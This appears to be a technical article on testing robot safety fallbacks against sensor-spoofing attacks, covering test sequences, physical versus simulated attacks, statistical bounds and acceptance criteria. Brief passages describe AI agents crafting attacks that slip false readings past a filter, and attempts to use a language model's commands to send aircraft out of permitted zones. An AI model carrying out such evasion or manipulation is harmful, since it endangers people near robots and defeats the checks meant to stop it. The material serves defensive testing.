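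Another option is to prepare the robot to fall well. *Guardians as You Fall* (2023) describes a learned method for four-legged robots that aims to reduce the forces on the body and joints during a fall and leave the robot in a position from which it can get up quickly. A fall lasts less than a second, so in principle the robot could follow a short stored sequence of commands without trusting its sensors, although it would need to know roughly which way it was falling.

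A prepared fall protects the robot better than it protects people. A 41-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres releases about 240 joules. That is slightly more than the 225 joules of a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second, which Sabouri considers enough to cause severe injury. A prepared fall is therefore a reasonable last resort in an empty area, but a poor standard response next to a worker.

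The most promising approach is probably for the robot to finish in a position it can hold without power. A humanoid could stop walking, kneel or sit, and then cut its power, which would be a true category 1 stop. It would still need a balance controller while lowering itself. If that takes three seconds, an attacker has three seconds to interfere, compared with half an hour if the robot stands that long waiting for someone to reset it. A four-legged robot can lie down even faster.

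Limiting the robot's speed near people makes it easier to stop. If a humanoid's foot extends 10 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, it can stop without another step at speeds up to about 0.37 metres per second. The limit has to be enforced somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as the isolated controller. It also slows the robot when nobody is attacking.

The robot can't always kneel. It may be on stairs, carrying something heavy, or close enough to a conveyor to hit it on the way down. In these situations, an operator could keep people away from the robot or give it a support, such as a rail or an overhead tether, that holds it up without power.

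## Testing a fallback before relying on it

Someone who has to approve a fallback, such as a warehouse's safety manager, should ask for evidence about the specific robot and the exact version of the fallback it will use. The evidence should show that the fallback brings the robot to its final state from any state its normal work produces, within the time budget, under every attack on a written list. A proof covers part of this, but only if its assumptions hold on the real machine. For example, if the proof assumes that the computer reboots in 0.4 seconds, somebody has to time the reboot while the computer is busy. A demonstration in which the robot stops at the press of a button is much weaker evidence, because the demonstrator chose the moment.

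### What to record

The test team needs a record that false sensor readings can't distort. During the attack on Park and Yoo's simulated swarm, the built-in alarms never went off, so anyone who searched the logs for alarms would have found 20 normal flights. A closer analysis of the residuals did reveal the attack, but measuring how far the drones had drifted required their true positions, which the simulator knew. On a real robot, the team has to measure them from outside, for instance with ceiling cameras that track markers on its body. The log should contain, all on one clock:

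- the true position and attitude
- the robot's state estimate and its residuals
- the commands from both controllers, and those that reached the motors
- the times of the attack, the alarm, the fallback's first command and the arrival in the final state

*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes MAYDAY, a framework that analyses drone crashes by combining telemetry, firmware logs and the physics of the flight.

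### The test sequence

| Test | Failure it reveals | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger the fallback from many normal states | Normal work takes the robot outside the real recoverable set | The margin h(x) falls below zero after a switch that the decision module rated as safe |
| Trigger it at the worst phase of motion | The stop works only if it starts at the right moment | Tilt or stopping time peaks at one point in the cycle |
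| Falsify each trusted input in turn | The fallback depends on something an attacker can reach | The state estimate and the true position separate while the residuals look normal |
| Trigger it repeatedly at an attacker's rhythm | Switching destabilises the robot or keeps it from working | Each switch causes a larger deviation than the last, or the main controller's share of the time falls towards zero |
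| Attack during a restart or handover | No controller is in charge, or the attacker's last command persists | The motor commands contain a gap, a frozen value or a jump |

The normal states should come from recordings of real work. When Sun and colleagues ran a humanoid's fallback from recorded states, the risky moments mostly occurred when the robot picked up or put down its object, while steady walking was mostly safe. Testing the fallback only during walking would have missed the problem. Testing from recorded states also exposes false-safe predictions by a monitor such as PRISM.

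Triggering the fallback at evenly spaced points in the motion is a better way to find the worst phase than triggering it at random. A trot with two cycles per second repeats every 500 milliseconds, so 50 runs cover it in steps of 10 milliseconds. With 50 random triggers, each step has a 36% chance of never being tested. The sweep should also include the hardest surroundings. Sabouri warns that an ordinary emergency stop on stairs can cause an uncontrolled fall, so runs on stairs need a tether.

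The list of trusted inputs should include everything the safety argument relies on, such as the clock, the stored home position and the stop message. The team should test each input with a jump, a slow drift, a frozen value and a wrong scale. The false values should also react to the robot's motion. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) describes an attack device on the vehicle that uses its own motion sensor to keep the detector's test value low. After testing each input alone, the team should falsify pairs that check each other, because redundancy checks fail when all inputs appear consistent, as *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) points out.

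Nobody knows in advance how often an attacker will trigger the fallback, so the team should test intervals from a tenth of a second to several minutes, and should also trigger it again immediately after each return to the main controller. The runs have to be long enough to reveal slow growth, since a deviation that grows by 2% per switch takes 35 switches to double.

For the last test, the attack should start at several points during the reboot, the handover to the fallback and the return. A team can run the whole sequence in simulation and then repeat the hardest cases on the real robot.

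### Separating the fallback's effect from the attack's

A failed run under attack doesn't show whether the attack or the defence caused the failure. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) uses a design that helps to separate them. AI agents wrote attack and defence programs for a humanoid over several generations, and each side revised its programs in response to the other's. The 176 runs covered four conditions:

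| Condition | Runs | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 8 | 8 |
| Defence only | 8 | 8 |
| Attack only | 40 | 10 |
| Attack and defence | 120 | 25 |

The defences looked harmless without an attack, but under attack the robot reached its goal in 21% of runs with a defence and 25% without one. Of the 120 runs with both an attack and a defence, 90 used attacks that had disrupted the undefended robot, and the robot reached its goal in 11 of them. The other 30 used attacks that had not disrupted the undefended robot, yet it reached its goal in only 14. The defence therefore probably caused some of the failures itself. These figures measure completed missions rather than safety, so a robot that stopped safely would still count as a failure. Still, a test without attacks can't establish how a defence affects mission completion during an attack.

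### Software-injected and physical attacks

Researchers usually inject attacks in software. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), for example, inserts false positions between a simulated sensor and the PX4 autopilot. Software injection is cheap and repeatable, and it avoids broadcasting false satellite signals outdoors, which is illegal in most countries. *RobResilience* (2026) simplifies further by representing attacks symbolically and bypassing the detector, so its results don't account for detection delays or missed attacks.

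A real attack signal has to pass through the physical sensor before it can affect the robot. An acoustic attack on a gyroscope requires precise aim at close range, and background noise, shielding or the sensor's mounting can weaken it, according to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). A false satellite signal has to displace the genuine one inside the receiver. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) lists effects that its simulations omit, including reflections, real noise and the receiver's tracking of competing signals.

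Software injection can be too harsh a test because it gives the attacker exact control over the false value. It can also be too lenient. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that simulators often ignore drift in motion sensors, reflected satellite signals and delays. In real flight, vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference can hide an attack or cause false alarms.

Combining sensors may also weaken an attack that works against one of them. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors.

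In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of attack, using a laser to make a lidar detect a nonexistent wall that moves in and out. This confuses software that locates a robot by comparing successive scans. The attack counted as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. It succeeded in 87.2% of simulated trials on average, and in nearly 100% of trials with a real laser and lidar.

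This is good evidence that the attack works outside a simulator, but it doesn't cleanly measure the gap between simulated and real results, because the simulations used recordings from a university campus and the real test took place indoors. The 100 runs on each recorded dataset were repeats of the localisation software with different random settings, not 100 separate attacks. The defence switches to motion sensors when the lidar's position estimate disagrees with them. It detected 97% of attacks, and 96% of its alarms were correct, but it was tested only in simulation.

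*Not an Accident* (2026) tested safety filters, including some based on control barrier functions, on a real humanoid robot. A search in simulation had found situations in which each filter failed. The researchers reproduced one randomly chosen situation per filter on the robot, and every filter failed again. The tests covered only the upper body and a stationary obstacle. They suggest that a failure found in simulation is worth taking seriously, but success in simulation remains weaker evidence.

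*Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (Tufekci and Tunc, 2026) describes a detector that ran on a physical drone, and reports 98% accuracy in identifying attacks such as false satellite signals and replayed commands. The system can respond by ordering the drone to land or fly home, but the accuracy figure does not measure whether the drone would then land safely.

A bench test can make simulated attacks more realistic. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* proposes recording genuine satellite signals, adding counterfeit ones and feeding both by cable into the receivers of drones on the ground. Nothing is broadcast, but the receivers have to process real signals. A team could record the receivers' output and replay it in thousands of simulated flights instead of adding an invented offset.

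### What zero failures prove

Suppose a fallback completes n independent runs without a collision. If its true collision probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a fallback completes 1,200 runs without a collision, as many runs as in SpecGuard's main simulated trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate is 0.25%. A fleet that triggers its fallbacks 1,000 times a day could then have up to 2.5 collisions a day on average. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 collision-free runs. A single collision in 1,200 runs would raise it to about 0.4%.

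The runs have to be independent. If a team repeats 60 scenarios 20 times each and the repetitions are nearly identical, it has 60 informative runs rather than 1,200, and the bound is 4.9%.

The bound also depends on which component the runs tested. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports 110 simulated attempts to use a language model's commands to make aircraft leave their permitted zone. The model declined 48 commands, a server that checks commands blocked the other 62, and no aircraft left the zone. The bound on the failure rate is 2.7% for the model and server together. The server received only 62 commands, so its own bound is 4.7%, which is the relevant figure if an attacker can manipulate the model.

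More importantly, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the sample, and an attacker doesn't choose conditions at random. Suppose the fallback always fails in one rare situation that makes up 0.1% of normal operation. Then 1,200 random runs have a 30% chance of never including it. An attacker who discovers that situation can wait for it or create it, and the fallback will then fail.

Laser attacks on lidar positioning show how much test conditions matter. Earlier random attacks had caused no major errors along or across a vehicle's path. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, calculated where on a route the positioning software depended most on features in a single direction, and aimed the laser there. This caused errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three common positioning programs on a moving ground vehicle. The vehicle used only lidar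 for positioning, so a robot with more sensors might have done better.

Attackers also adapt to the defence. In the self-play study, the attacking agents gradually increased a false tilt reading so that its early values passed the filter, and kept another false reading just below the alarm threshold. A team should therefore search deliberately for failures as well as running random tests. The search can vary the attack's timing, size and target to bring the robot as close to its limits as possible. A search that finds no failures doesn't give the probability of one, so the team should report how many attacks it tried and what the attacker was allowed to know.

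### Proposed targets for detection

Sabouri suggests targets for an attack detector on a four-legged robot. It should raise an alarm within 250 milliseconds, detect more than 90% of attacks on control signals, keep false alarms below 1% per gait phase during normal changes of terrain, and use less than 10% of the available processor time. These proposed targets are not based on measured performance, and no dataset of attacks on four-legged robots exists to test them with. For comparison, Sabouri's survey reports that standard residual tests detect 35 to 75% of attacks in typical robotic environments, with 5% false alarms.

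The targets may also be too lenient. The limit of 250 milliseconds is half a gait cycle at two cycles per second, but Sabouri estimates elsewhere that corrupted sensors destabilise such a robot in less than 50 milliseconds. An alarm after 250 milliseconds would be too late for many sensor attacks. A designer should set the alarm limit by taking the time the robot has before it becomes unstable and subtracting the time needed for the handover.

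A trotting robot might go through four half-cycles a second. If each counts as a gait phase, a false-alarm rate of 1% could mean a false alarm every 25 seconds, on average, while the robot crosses changing terrain. A detection rate of 90% may also be too low to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that at least one of ten does is 65%.

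### An acceptance list

The team should set its thresholds before testing, or it may settle on values that the robot happens to meet. An approver can then check the following:

1. The fallback reached its final state from every sampled normal state. The report gives the number of independent runs, the resulting bound and the way the team chose the states.
2. On the real robot, the slowest detection, handover and restart together fit within the shortest time budget, including at the worst phase of motion.
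3. No single false input defeats the fallback. If one does, the designers have protected that input or restricted where the robot may work.
4. People who didn't build the fallback have searched for attacks that defeat it, and the team has fixed and retested every failure they found.
5. The team has tested each vulnerable sensor with a physical signal, at least on a bench.
6. Availability without an attack meets its target during normal work. The same bound applies to false alarms, so showing fewer than one needless stop per 100 hours takes about 300 hours without any.
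7. Availability under repeated attack meets a separate target at the worst rhythm the team found. If an attacker can trigger the fallback every ten minutes and each switch costs four minutes of work, availability is 60%, and the operator has to decide in advance whether that is acceptable or when a person should step in.
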